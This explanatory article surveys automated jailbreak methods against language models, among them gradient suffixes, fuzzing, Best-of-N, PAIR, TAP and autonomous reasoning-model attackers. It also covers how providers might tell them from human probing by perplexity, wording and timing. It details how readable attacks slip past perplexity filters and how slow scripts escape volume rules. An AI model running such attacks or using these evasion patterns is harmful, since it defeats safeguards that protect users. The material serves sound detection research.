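# Telling automated attacks on AI models from human probing

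## What counts as an automated attack, and what counts as human probing?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop them from giving some kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. People have searched for jailbreaks by hand since the first public chatbots appeared. In this human probing, a person writes a prompt, reads the reply, changes the wording and tries again. Since 2023 researchers have also published automated attacks, which are programs that run the same search unaided, using anywhere from a dozen to several hundred thousand prompts. Either approach can be used by criminals or by red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses and have them fixed.

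The provider, meaning the company that hosts a model and answers requests to it, has practical reasons to want to know whether an attacker is a program or a person. A program can repeat an attack thousands of times overnight and spread it over many accounts, while a person is slower and often more inventive. But the provider sees only the requests it receives, and how much it can learn from them depends heavily on the method of attack.

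### Safeguards, and what a provider can observe

A hosted model usually has three kinds of safeguards. Refusal training during the model's development makes it more likely to decline harmful requests. Safety classifiers are separate models that check the prompt, the reply or both, and block what they classify as unsafe. Account enforcement means that the provider warns, restricts or bans accounts that repeatedly cause trouble.

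Much early research tested attacks against the model alone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, placed filters before and after the model and counted a jailbreak as successful only if it passed both and drew out a harmful answer. Nearly every attack method they tried was detectable by at least one filter, but a provider's protection depends heavily on which filters it runs. When one automated method targeted the open model Mistral-7B, between 1% and 55% of its prompts got through, depending on the filter.

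A classifier that marks a prompt or reply as suspicious can also leave a flag, a record that remains after the conversation ends and that the provider can count against the account. With each request, the provider also receives the text, the time of arrival, the account or access key, the network address and some details of the connecting software. For paid accounts, it has payment data as well.

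This record has gaps. A company that builds a product on a hosted model may send thousands of customers' questions through a single account. Someone who downloads an open model, whose weights (internal parameters) are public, can attack it on their own computer without sending anything to a provider. The log also has no field that records whether a person typed the text. Researchers who studied the logs of Crucible, a platform of AI hacking challenges, had to infer this from the way the prompts arrived.

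### The loop behind every automated attack

An automated attack pipeline is a program that proposes a prompt, sends it, scores the reply and uses the score to choose the next prompt, until it succeeds or runs out of budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the cycle as propose, score, select and update, and they fit human attackers into the same scheme. In a contest they organised, with more than 500 participants, people typed one attempt at a time into a text box, watched the target respond, kept what worked and revised it. Programs and people both search this way, but the speed of the search, its length and the kind of change from one attempt to the next might distinguish them.

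The score a pipeline can use depends on its access to the model. White-box access means having the weights, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to the prompt would shift the model's output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the responses. Some services return the probabilities the model assigned to each word, but most customers of a hosted model get just the text, or a refusal.

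### The main families

Gradient-optimised suffixes became widely known in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The method needs white-box access. It adds a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) to a harmful request, then swaps tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients to find swaps that make a compliant reply more likely. Nasr and colleagues note that the standard setting takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials for a suffix of only 20 tokens. The resulting suffix is usually an unreadable mix of word fragments, code and punctuation.

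Those 256,000 trials often appear beside the query counts of other methods, which is misleading for anyone who monitors a hosted model, because the trials run on the attacker's own hardware. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on three small open models and then sent the finished suffix to commercial chatbots. It worked in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in 2.1% on Claude. The provider receives one strange prompt and doesn't see the search that produced it, so a stateful monitor, which judges a prompt in the light of earlier ones, has no earlier prompts to compare it with. The same is true of any pipeline that an attacker first runs to completion on an open model, including pipelines that write fluent English.

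Fuzzing is a software testing method older than language models, in which testers mutate known inputs, at random or by rule, and keep those that cause a failure. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) applied it to jailbreaks, using only black-box access. It starts with templates written by people, which can hold any harmful question, and generates variants of them, so the wording of an attack is part human and part machine. A refinement, *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), needed about 20 queries per jailbreak on GPT-4o, compared with about 73 for *GPTFUZZER*. In a log, signs of fuzzing are the same template recurring with altered sentences and unrelated questions appearing inside the same template.

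In mass sampling, the results of earlier attempts don't shape later ones. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent the same request up to 10,000 times with random capitals, shuffled letters and similar noise, until one version got through. That happened for 89% of the test requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A run with 100 variants on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded for half of the requests. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about one time in five, so an attacker who already has a working prompt may still have to send it several times. Mass sampling leaves many near-copies of one sentence, each misspelt differently, and is probably the easiest to recognise of the families described here.

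Automation is far less obvious when the prompts come from an attacker model, a language model that writes and revises prompts aimed at another model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a judge scores each reply and the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score before it tries again. The prompts are readable prose that relies on role-play, argument or appeals to authority. Successful attacks took between 10 and 56 queries on average, depending on the target.

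Those averages leave out failed attempts, which also appear in the provider's log. PAIR sent at most 90 queries per request. It jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% of the requests, using an average of 23.7 queries on each of those. If each failure is counted at the full 90 queries, GPT-4 received roughly 120 queries for every success. The same calculation gives about 2,200 for Llama-2, where only 4% of requests succeeded. PAIR ran 30 attempts in parallel, each at most three prompts long, and sent every prompt to the target in a new conversation.

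*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, Tree of Attacks with Pruning. At each step the attacker model writes several variants, and a second model discards the unpromising ones before anything goes to the target. On GPT-4 this raised the success rate from 60% to 90% while the average number of queries fell from 37.7 to 28.8. Without pruning, TAP needed nearly twice as many queries. So even in a live attack on a hosted model, much of the search can stay on the attacker's side. The attacker model can also be small. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes trained attackers of one billion parameters that succeed against much bigger models. A model of that size runs on an ordinary computer, where no other provider could notice what it is doing.

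In PAIR and TAP, the researchers designed the search and the attacker model wrote the text. Agents also do the planning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. They gave the models a written instruction to jailbreak nine other models, then let them run for ten turns without intervening. Each conversation opened with a greeting and moved gradually towards the harmful request. The most common tactics were flattery and rapport-building, followed by claims of an educational or research purpose.

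The headline success rate of 97% counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a fully harmful answer. But individual attackers, each with nine targets, ranged from 13% to 90%, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave fully harmful answers to just 3% of the requests. For detection, the success rate matters less than what the traffic looks like. Each attack consists of ten readable messages in one conversation, about what a curious person might send during a coffee break. Agents with memory can use even fewer queries. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes one that builds its own library of strategies and uses 87% fewer queries on average than PAIR, though building the library takes additional queries.

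### Which families matter now

Most of the models in the early experiments are several generations old, so their success rates are out of date, but the attack designs have lasted better. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 116 jailbreak attacks from literature up to August 2026, and it includes PAIR and TAP alongside newer fuzzers and agents that collect strategies. It reports that attacks through the prompt often need many queries or a lot of computation and often transfer poorly to strongly defended models. The newer attacks also target parts of a system outside the chat window. One plants text in an AI agent's stored memory, and the text takes effect in a later interaction, so the attack and its result appear in different parts of the log.

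Recent comparisons favour search by language models over search by gradients. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases and GCG in 24.1% against the same open model, Qwen3-4B. These figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will process for somebody else, so they do not carry over directly to jailbreaks. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in only about 5% of cases, and attack strings optimised on small open models did not transfer. Transferring attacks from a small open model to a commercial one, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023, seems much less feasible today, at least for suffixes of this type.

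It is too early to dismiss gradient-based attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new white-box attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model for safety classification, the new algorithms reached success rates of up to 80% on unseen requests, compared with at most 50% for the older ones. This kind of research runs entirely on open models, so providers will see only the finished attacks, if they see any.

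Some automated attacks still use very large numbers of queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated search that took 660,000 queries to defeat Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 to defeat GPT-5's input classifier. The search drew so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have lost access, but it produced a short text that also worked on questions not used in the search. The automated attacks of most concern in 2026 therefore differ widely in volume, from a few dozen fluent prompts written by an attacker model to hundreds of thousands of conspicuous queries against a classifier.

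### A scale, and three separate questions

Many attacks fall between one person typing prompts and a fully automatic search. The most manual of these involve pasting a published prompt. JailbreakChat, a website, collected such prompts from early 2023, and its users voted on which ones worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the site's archives, splits each attack into an exploit, the reusable text, and a payload, the specific harmful request. Someone who borrows an exploit may write only the payload. A person with a script can try a whole list of borrowed exploits in minutes. In more automated attacks, an attacker model drafts the prompts and a person chooses among them, while fully automatic attacks run without human supervision.

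Piet and colleagues left optimised attacks out of their study because they judged them to be rarer than human-written ones, expensive, and difficult to carry out without expertise. That was a fair reading of their data, which end in December 2023. The argument from cost and skill is much weaker when an attacker can run random variants for $9 or give a reasoning model one page of instructions.

Even data that researchers label as human can include scripted attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that some contestants may have submitted entries automatically, which complicates their comparison between people and programs. Across 29 scenarios, nearly all of them defended, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries each. The best single contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. Total volume doesn't clearly separate people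 from programs either. Davies and colleagues note that when Anthropic invited people to attack an earlier version of its classifiers, the participants produced more than 300,000 chat interactions in about 3,700 hours of work. That total is nearly half the size of the automated search against the same family of classifiers, but it averages only about 80 interactions per person-hour.

Automated attacks are hard to distinguish from human probing partly because people treat "automated" as a single property. Whether a program sent a prompt, whether a program wrote it, and whether its purpose is harmful are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

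| Case | Who sent it? | Who wrote it? | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user pastes a template from a jailbreak site | Person | Another person | Curiosity, testing or harm |
| A user pastes a suffix computed on an open model | Person | Program | Curiosity, testing or harm |
| A safety team replays a public set of old jailbreaks every night | Program | People | Testing |
| A shop's help desk forwards its customers' questions to a model | Program | People | Ordinary business |
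| An attacker model runs a search unattended | Program | Program | Testing or harm |

Timing and volume help show whether a person or a program sent a prompt. Wording helps show which of them wrote it, but it is a clearer clue for some prompts than for others. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some optimised prompts contain highly artificial strings while others stay fairly fluent. If a prompt in a slow, hand-typed session ends in a garbled suffix, the suffix is good evidence that a program wrote the text but no evidence that a program sent it.

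Purpose is the hardest of the three to infer from a log. Researchers built PAIR and TAP to test models, but anyone with access to a model can use the same methods maliciously. A red team that has an agreement with the provider can say in advance which accounts it will use, but without that notice, its prompts may be identical to a criminal's.

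## Does the wording of a prompt show that a machine wrote it?

A prompt's wording is evidence of who or what composed it, regardless of who sent it. In the summer of 2023 it looked like very good evidence, because GCG produced suffixes that hardly anyone would type. Researchers needed only a measure of how strange a text was, and language models already provided one.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number, which is high when the text is improbable. For a text x of t tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

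PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Suppose the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Each token in a garbled suffix might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, which gives a perplexity of 10,000.

Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide a short garbled stretch. If five of those garbled tokens follow 95 ordinary ones, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 6. A windowed filter therefore scores short runs of tokens separately. A ten-token window that covers the five garbled tokens and the five before them has a perplexity of 200, which stands out.

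The result also depends on which model computes the perplexity. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold is meaningful only for the model used to set it.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they tested scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores were common in prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. A threshold on perplexity alone would have raised many false alarms.

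Adding the prompt's length solved most of this problem. A GCG prompt consists of a complete request and a long suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme scores were only a few words long. A classifier that used both features caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas's published accuracy scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. However, only 4% of their ordinary prompts came from people chatting with a model. Most of the rest came from collections of instructions and questions, which are probably tidier than real traffic. The same classifier caught none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written.

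Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one on five small open models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter, and practically none passed the windowed one. The plain filter wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions. The windowed filter wrongly flagged about 9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the scoring model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one in ten innocent queries untenable. They suggested using the filter to trigger further checks, or as one clue among several in identifying malicious users.

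A typing error can cause a false alarm. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), doubling the final letter of "This film is good" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. That is above 997, the best simple threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found, also with GPT-2.

### Readable attacks

Jain and colleagues also tried to make GCG produce less conspicuous text by optimising for low perplexity as well as attack success. The optimiser could rarely achieve both. At the strongest setting where the attack was still of some use, only 20% of suffixes passed the windowed filter, and the researchers thought evading such filters might be difficult.

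Within weeks, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) overcame that difficulty by building a suffix from left to right, choosing each token both for its effect on the target model and for how naturally it continued the text. The suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, against a median of 126 for more than 20,000 real user prompts, so they were typically more predictable than what people wrote. With a filter set to flag 10% of real prompts, GCG's success rate on unseen requests fell from 96% to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 88%. To push AutoDAN's rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of real prompts.

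The score of 12 probably makes the method look better than it is, because the scoring model was a larger version of the model used to build the suffixes. Suffixes built on two other models scored 42 and 63, which is still well below the median for real users. The suffixes that scored 63 were built on a model unrelated to the scoring model.

Later tests had similar results. When a perplexity filter was tightened in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), the number of GCG prompts that got through fell from 424 to 213, but the number of AutoDAN prompts fell only from 1,040 to 1,038. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. It adds that the filter may require almost no extra computation, because a model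 already computes the probabilities used to calculate perplexity.

The most lopsided result is in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), where a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. Those records come from only 100 prompts, each run on six models and checked at five thresholds. Most of the prompts came from forums, code repositories and other public sources, so the result confirms that the filter misses fluent jailbreaks but doesn't isolate the ones that machines wrote.

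Perplexity still has some value against programs that try to write naturally. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of 735 real user prompts. The filter caught every random-looking attack prompt and about two-thirds of those that a language model had made more natural. These prompts had harmless content and were meant to make a model generate far too much text, so the rate might be different for jailbreaks. Together, the tests suggest that a program probably produced any stretch of very high perplexity in a long prompt, unless code or a foreign language explains it, but that low perplexity is not evidence that a person wrote the prompt.

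### Templates, encodings and sameness

When machine-written text is readable, the clearest signs of automation often appear only when several prompts are compared. Many pipelines insert one harmful question after another into a fixed template, so the surrounding text is identical in every prompt. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that takes the exploit, or reusable text, from a suspicious prompt, combines it with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor detected GCG and AutoDAN suffixes that were missing from the training data of their conventional detector.

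That monitor shows that a template works but doesn't identify who is using it. People reuse templates too. JailbreakChat listed its most popular prompts first, so a hundred accounts that send the same template may belong to a hundred people who visited the same page. An exact match shows copying, but it suggests a program only when there is other evidence, such as small, rule-like changes that a person would have no reason to make.

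Unusual encoding is easy to detect, but it is better evidence of an attack than of automation because people use it too. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. A tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, usually keeps a common word whole but breaks a cipher or scrambled spelling into many short pieces, so the average falls. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, reproduce a conversation in which a human red-teamer disguised a request with Unicode characters that resemble ordinary letters.

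Similarity among texts from one source may be a more useful sign of machine writing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents that a language model had written to sabotage systems that look up information before they answer. In one test set, ordinary documents had an average perplexity of 29 with a standard deviation of 101, while the machine-written ones averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 2. A perplexity test on individual documents did barely better than chance, because many ordinary documents also score around 12. But it would be very unusual for a few hundred texts from one source to all score between 8 and 16. The researchers scored documents one at a time, so it is unknown how well a test of the whole batch would work.

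Vocabulary shows a similar pattern. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) scored 2,000 opening messages from each of several sources, with higher scores for messages that shared fewer words. Messages from real users scored 94%, and those from GPT-4o, instructed to act like a user, scored 74%. A provider could measure this without judging any single message, but it would first need a reason to group the messages. Messages to a busy help desk whose customers all ask about late parcels would also score low.

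### Real users and simulated users

GPT-4o simulated a user in that experiment because developers want to test chatbots without recruiting people. Research on such simulated users provides the best available description of how a language model writes when it takes the human side of a conversation, as an attacker model does.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulators attempt the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations. In each conversation, a person had pursued one task over at least four turns. The table gives averages for real users and four of the simulators. UserLM is a model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, and the others are general-purpose models told to act as a human user. Higher vocabulary values mean more varied wording, and a grammar checker counted the errors.

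| Who wrote the user's side | Turns | Words per conversation | Vocabulary | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 59 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 112 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 113 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 153 | 9.9 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 21 | 10.8 |

Most people would probably look first for a lack of typos. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customer-service conversations, judges who recognised a simulated user explained how they could tell. For simulators based on the Gemini and Doubao models, they cited a lack of human imperfections, such as typos, fillers and unfinished sentences, in 94% to 99% of cases, and overly neat sentence structure in 41% to 51%. But in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 made errors at about the human rate, while the older models made far fewer, so a detector can no longer rely on clean spelling.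 The count doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 made the same kinds of error as people.

Length has been a more reliable sign. GPT-5.2 wrote more than four times as much as the real users, and over 2,100 words per conversation when it had a detailed persona to play. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 15.3% of human turns were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found similar numbers of turns and words per turn for real and simulated users. In that study, 39.2% of simulated turns contained polite wording such as "please", "thank you" or an apology, compared with 19.9% of human turns. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also describes simulated customers as more polite and evasive about blame, and real ones as blunter and often confrontational when a service has failed them.

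Real users are also vaguer than simulated ones and give details more gradually. In one example from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, a simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. A real customer asks for help with a return, gives a first name, and supplies the rest when asked. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared real chat messages with a model's reconstructions of them and found that they differed most in how information was spread across the conversation. The pattern probably arises because developers train assistants to be complete, clear and cooperative. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants made worse simulated users.

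The findings are consistent enough to conclude that simulated users write differently from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between them and real users. Training on real messages can close parts of this gap. UserLM, which was trained this way, wrote opening messages as varied as people's. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, however, it overcorrected, using fewer words than real users and a much narrower vocabulary. How hard it is for an attacker to imitate real users well is a separate question.

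These findings may not apply to jailbreaks, because the simulated users were planning trips and returning parcels. An ordinary user's message averages about 21 words in the data of Liu and colleagues. The public jailbreak prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected averaged about 400 tokens, and many of them set up elaborate fictional scenes with several characters. A long, detailed, well-organised prompt is therefore unusual for a customer but normal for someone pasting a jailbreak. Politeness is also an unreliable clue, because human attackers and attacker models both use flattery and patience as tactics. None of these simulation studies compared attacker models with human attackers, which researchers would need to do to find out which stylistic signs remain useful.

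### Detectors of machine-written text on short prompts

Companies also sell general detectors of machine-written text, mostly for essays and articles. Naous and colleagues used one, Pangram, to measure how natural their simulated users sounded. They cite earlier work in which Pangram was almost perfectly accurate. They gave it only messages of 50 to 200 tokens, so it had enough text for a reliable prediction.

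Most chat messages are shorter than that. The average message in the conversations that Liu and colleagues studied is 21 words, or roughly 30 tokens, so a detector's accuracy on longer passages is weak evidence of how well it works on typical prompts. A real user's whole conversation, at 150 words, would just about fit the range, but a detector that pools the messages has to assume that one author wrote all of them. That assumption is wrong when a user types two questions and then pastes in a template.

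*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* gives a rough idea of how well single messages written by humans and machines can be told apart. The researchers hid the last user message in each of about 1,000 real conversations and had GPT-5 reconstruct it from what came before. A language model then scored both versions for how much they resembled a real user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of 998 pairs, the two tied in 24.9%, and the reconstruction scored higher in 11.8%. The difference is therefore measurable on average, but the real message failed to score higher in more than a third of pairs. A provider would have a harder task, because it receives one message without a matching real version to compare it with.

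Jailbreak prompts are often long enough for a detector of machine-written text to work with, at least when the attack fits into one prompt. An attack spread over ten short turns gives the detector much less text to work with.

### Comparing human and automated jailbreaks

A more direct approach would be to compare jailbreaks written by people with jailbreaks written by programs. The best-known human collection is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Red-teamers had up to 30 minutes to get a model to produce a specific harmful answer, and up to three of them could try the same request independently. They succeeded on more than 70% of the requests against defences whose developers had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. On the three defences where Li and colleagues ran automated attacks,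 the human success rate was between 20 and 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated methods.

The automated attacks had to succeed within a single turn, while the people could hold a conversation, so this comparison can't show how much of the people's advantage came from human authorship and how much came from the extra turns. Nearly 92% of the people's successful jailbreaks on the main benchmark took more than one turn. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns, because its code was not yet available.

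Skill and effort differed as well. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release, while the programs ran with default settings. A few differences favoured the programs. For example, two of the six methods had access to the model's weights, which the people lacked. The experiment shows that a defence can hold against single-turn automated attacks and still fail against experts in conversation, but not that people are inherently better attackers. Automated attacks are also no longer limited to a single turn, since agents such as those of Hagendorff and colleagues now conduct ten-turn jailbreaks.

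The same confounding limits what these conversations can show about wording. A classifier trained to separate them from GCG or PAIR prompts might score very well just by detecting that a message belongs to a longer exchange. Restricting the comparison to single-turn jailbreaks would probably leave only a few dozen human examples. The collection also includes only successful attempts, all written by native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees. People who probe a chatbot in a second language may write quite differently.

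Other collections of human attacks add variety, but they don't include a matched comparison with machine-written ones. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,364 multi-turn dialogues in Italian through a red-teaming challenge and sorted the attacks into seven families by how they work, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. Attacker models use those three as well, so an attack's family is weak evidence of whether a person or a program wrote it. A fair test would give people and programs the same target, the same requests and the same number of turns, then compare everything they wrote, including failed attempts.

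### Attack detectors and authorship

Published jailbreak detectors are of little help because nearly all of them are designed to detect malicious prompts, not machine-written ones. Piet and colleagues trained theirs to label a prompt as benign or malicious. Xin and colleagues scored safety filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. When PAIR's attacker model wrote the jailbreaks for Llama-2, individual filters flagged between 24% and 99% of the prompts before they reached the model. These figures measure how well each filter recognises a dangerous prompt, and they would be the same if a person had typed the same words.

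*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that relies entirely on wording but couldn't have learned anything about automation, because its data contain no category for text that a program wrote. The data are 2,302 prompts from a platform where medical students interview simulated patients. The system estimates how professional, medically relevant, ethical and on-topic a message is, and uses those four scores to predict whether the student is attempting a jailbreak. The best version was right for 90% of the test prompts.

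There are sensible reasons for this. A provider that wants to block instructions for a weapon has to block them whoever asks. Reviewers can also read a prompt and agree on whether it is harmful, but nobody can say with confidence whether a person or a machine wrote a logged prompt, so training data for detecting authorship are scarce. Perplexity filters are the exception, but only by accident. Alon and Kamfonas set out to classify prompts by intention and deliberately included human attacks. Their classifier caught almost all the machine-made attacks and none of the human ones because it was detecting the garbled text that one kind of program produced.

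Even with perfect labels, whether a machine wrote a prompt would often have no yes-or-no answer. Many people draft a prompt themselves and have a chatbot correct the grammar, translate it or make it clearer. The idea and purpose are theirs, but much of the wording comes from a model. A detector can correctly identify that wording as machine-written, but a provider would be wrong to treat the result as a sign of an automated attack. Fuzzing creates the opposite problem, because a program generates variations of a template that a person wrote, so an automated attack can contain much human wording.

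Detectors can wrongly flag people who write in a second language, whether or not they use a chatbot to edit their prompts. Misspellings and foreign words in an unedited prompt can push its perplexity above a filter's threshold. If a chatbot tidies the prompt first, the result may look like an attacker model wrote it.

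## Do timing and volume show that a script is sending the prompts?

A program doesn't have to read, think and type between prompts as a person does, so it can send far more prompts and space them far more evenly. The best public evidence on how well volume and timing distinguish scripts from people in practice comes from a site where people attack language models as a sport.

### The Crucible study

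Dreadnode, an AI security company, runs Crucible, a free collection of challenges in which users try to make a language model reveal a secret or break a rule. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of Crucible's logs, from February 2024 to March 2025, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users could type into a chat page or connect their own software, and Dreadnode supplied sample code for the second option. The median user made 18 attempts, while the busiest made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total.

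Mulla and colleagues divided the logs into sessions, each a run of attempts by one user on one challenge with no pause longer than five minutes. They discarded sessions shorter than a second and sorted the remaining 19,823 into automated and manual in three stages.

The first stage used simple rules that counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any 60 seconds. A session counted as manual if it had 10 or fewer requests. The rules labelled 7,603 sessions, and the researchers also labelled 159 by hand.

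In the second stage they trained a classifier on these labels, using the number of requests, the variety of network (IP) addresses, the regularity of the timing and the share of repeated requests. The number of requests contributed most to its decisions, with an importance score of 9,875. Address variety scored 6,106 and timing regularity 4,640.

In the third stage, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o judged the sessions that the classifier had rated as likely enough to be automated. Both models received each session's statistics and the text of its prompts. The final count was 868 automated sessions and 18,944 manual ones.

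### What the labels measure

Volume ranked first partly because Mulla and colleagues' rules used the number of requests to label sessions as automated, and the classifier learned from those labels. Address variety, which ranked second, doesn't appear in the rules, but it may still not be independent evidence. The paper doesn't define its "IP diversity ratio". If it is the number of addresses divided by the number of requests, a session of 500 requests from one address scores 1/500, and the ratio largely measures volume. Timing isn't fully independent either, because the rule about 40 requests in a minute selects sessions with very short gaps between requests.

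The 159 hand-labelled sessions could have shown how often the classifier was right, but Mulla and colleagues published no error rate for them.

The judges could correct some mistakes, since they also read the prompts. However, Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions automated and GPT-4o labelled 881, so their labels differed on at least 301 sessions. The judges also received only the sessions the classifier passed to them, so they could reject its false alarms but couldn't find the automated sessions it had missed.

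Mulla and colleagues say they combined the judges' votes by majority rule, but they describe labelling a session automated if any judge did. That should give at least 881 automated sessions, and they report 868. Another 11 sessions, which apparently mixed automated and manual activity, are in neither total, but adding them only brings the count to 879. A later filtering step might explain the small gap, but the published description isn't enough to reproduce the final labels.

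The volume figures have a bigger problem. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but multiplying 472.5 by 868 gives about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the dataset contains. The averages do fit if they describe pairs of one user and one challenge. There are 6,627 such pairs, and the user automated at least part of the work in 347 of them. With 472.5 attempts for each of those and 8.0 for each of the other 6,280, the total is about 214,200, almost exactly the size of the dataset. The paper's headline figure, that 5.2% of users automated, also seems to count pairs, because 347 is 5.2% of 6,627. Those 347 pairs could come from anywhere between a dozen and 347 people.

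On this reading, about 5% of the pairs produced roughly three-quarters of the traffic. A crude volume rule would therefore catch most of the automated requests on a site like Crucible. It would do much worse at counting automated attacks, because many are small. The table applies the study's first-stage rules to attacks described earlier, assuming each runs as a single session.

| Automated attack | Prompts sent | Label under the Crucible rules |
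| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning models attacking over ten turns | 10 | Manual |
| TurboFuzzLLM | About 20 per jailbreak | None |
| PAIR | Up to 90 per harmful request | Automated only if more than 40 arrive within a minute |
| Best-of-N | Up to 10,000 per harmful request | Automated once it passes 1,000 |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 660,000 against one set of classifiers | Automated |

The reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study attack without human help, but they would count as manual by definition. The rules would also miss slow scripts. A script that waits six minutes between prompts starts a new session each time, so each session contains one request. A single request has no duration, so these sessions might be excluded from the dataset. If they were kept, the rules would label them manual.

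Mulla and colleagues think they more often made the opposite error, labelling some people with steady habits as automated. This may have happened on a challenge called popcorn, where users attack a chatbot connected to a database. The study counts 85% of popcorn's 26 users as automated, compared with 11% or less on 27 of the 30 challenges. Many of the prompts contain database commands, which look like a program's output even when a person types them, so the judges, who read the text, may have mistaken some people for scripts. Or popcorn may have attracted people who write scripts.

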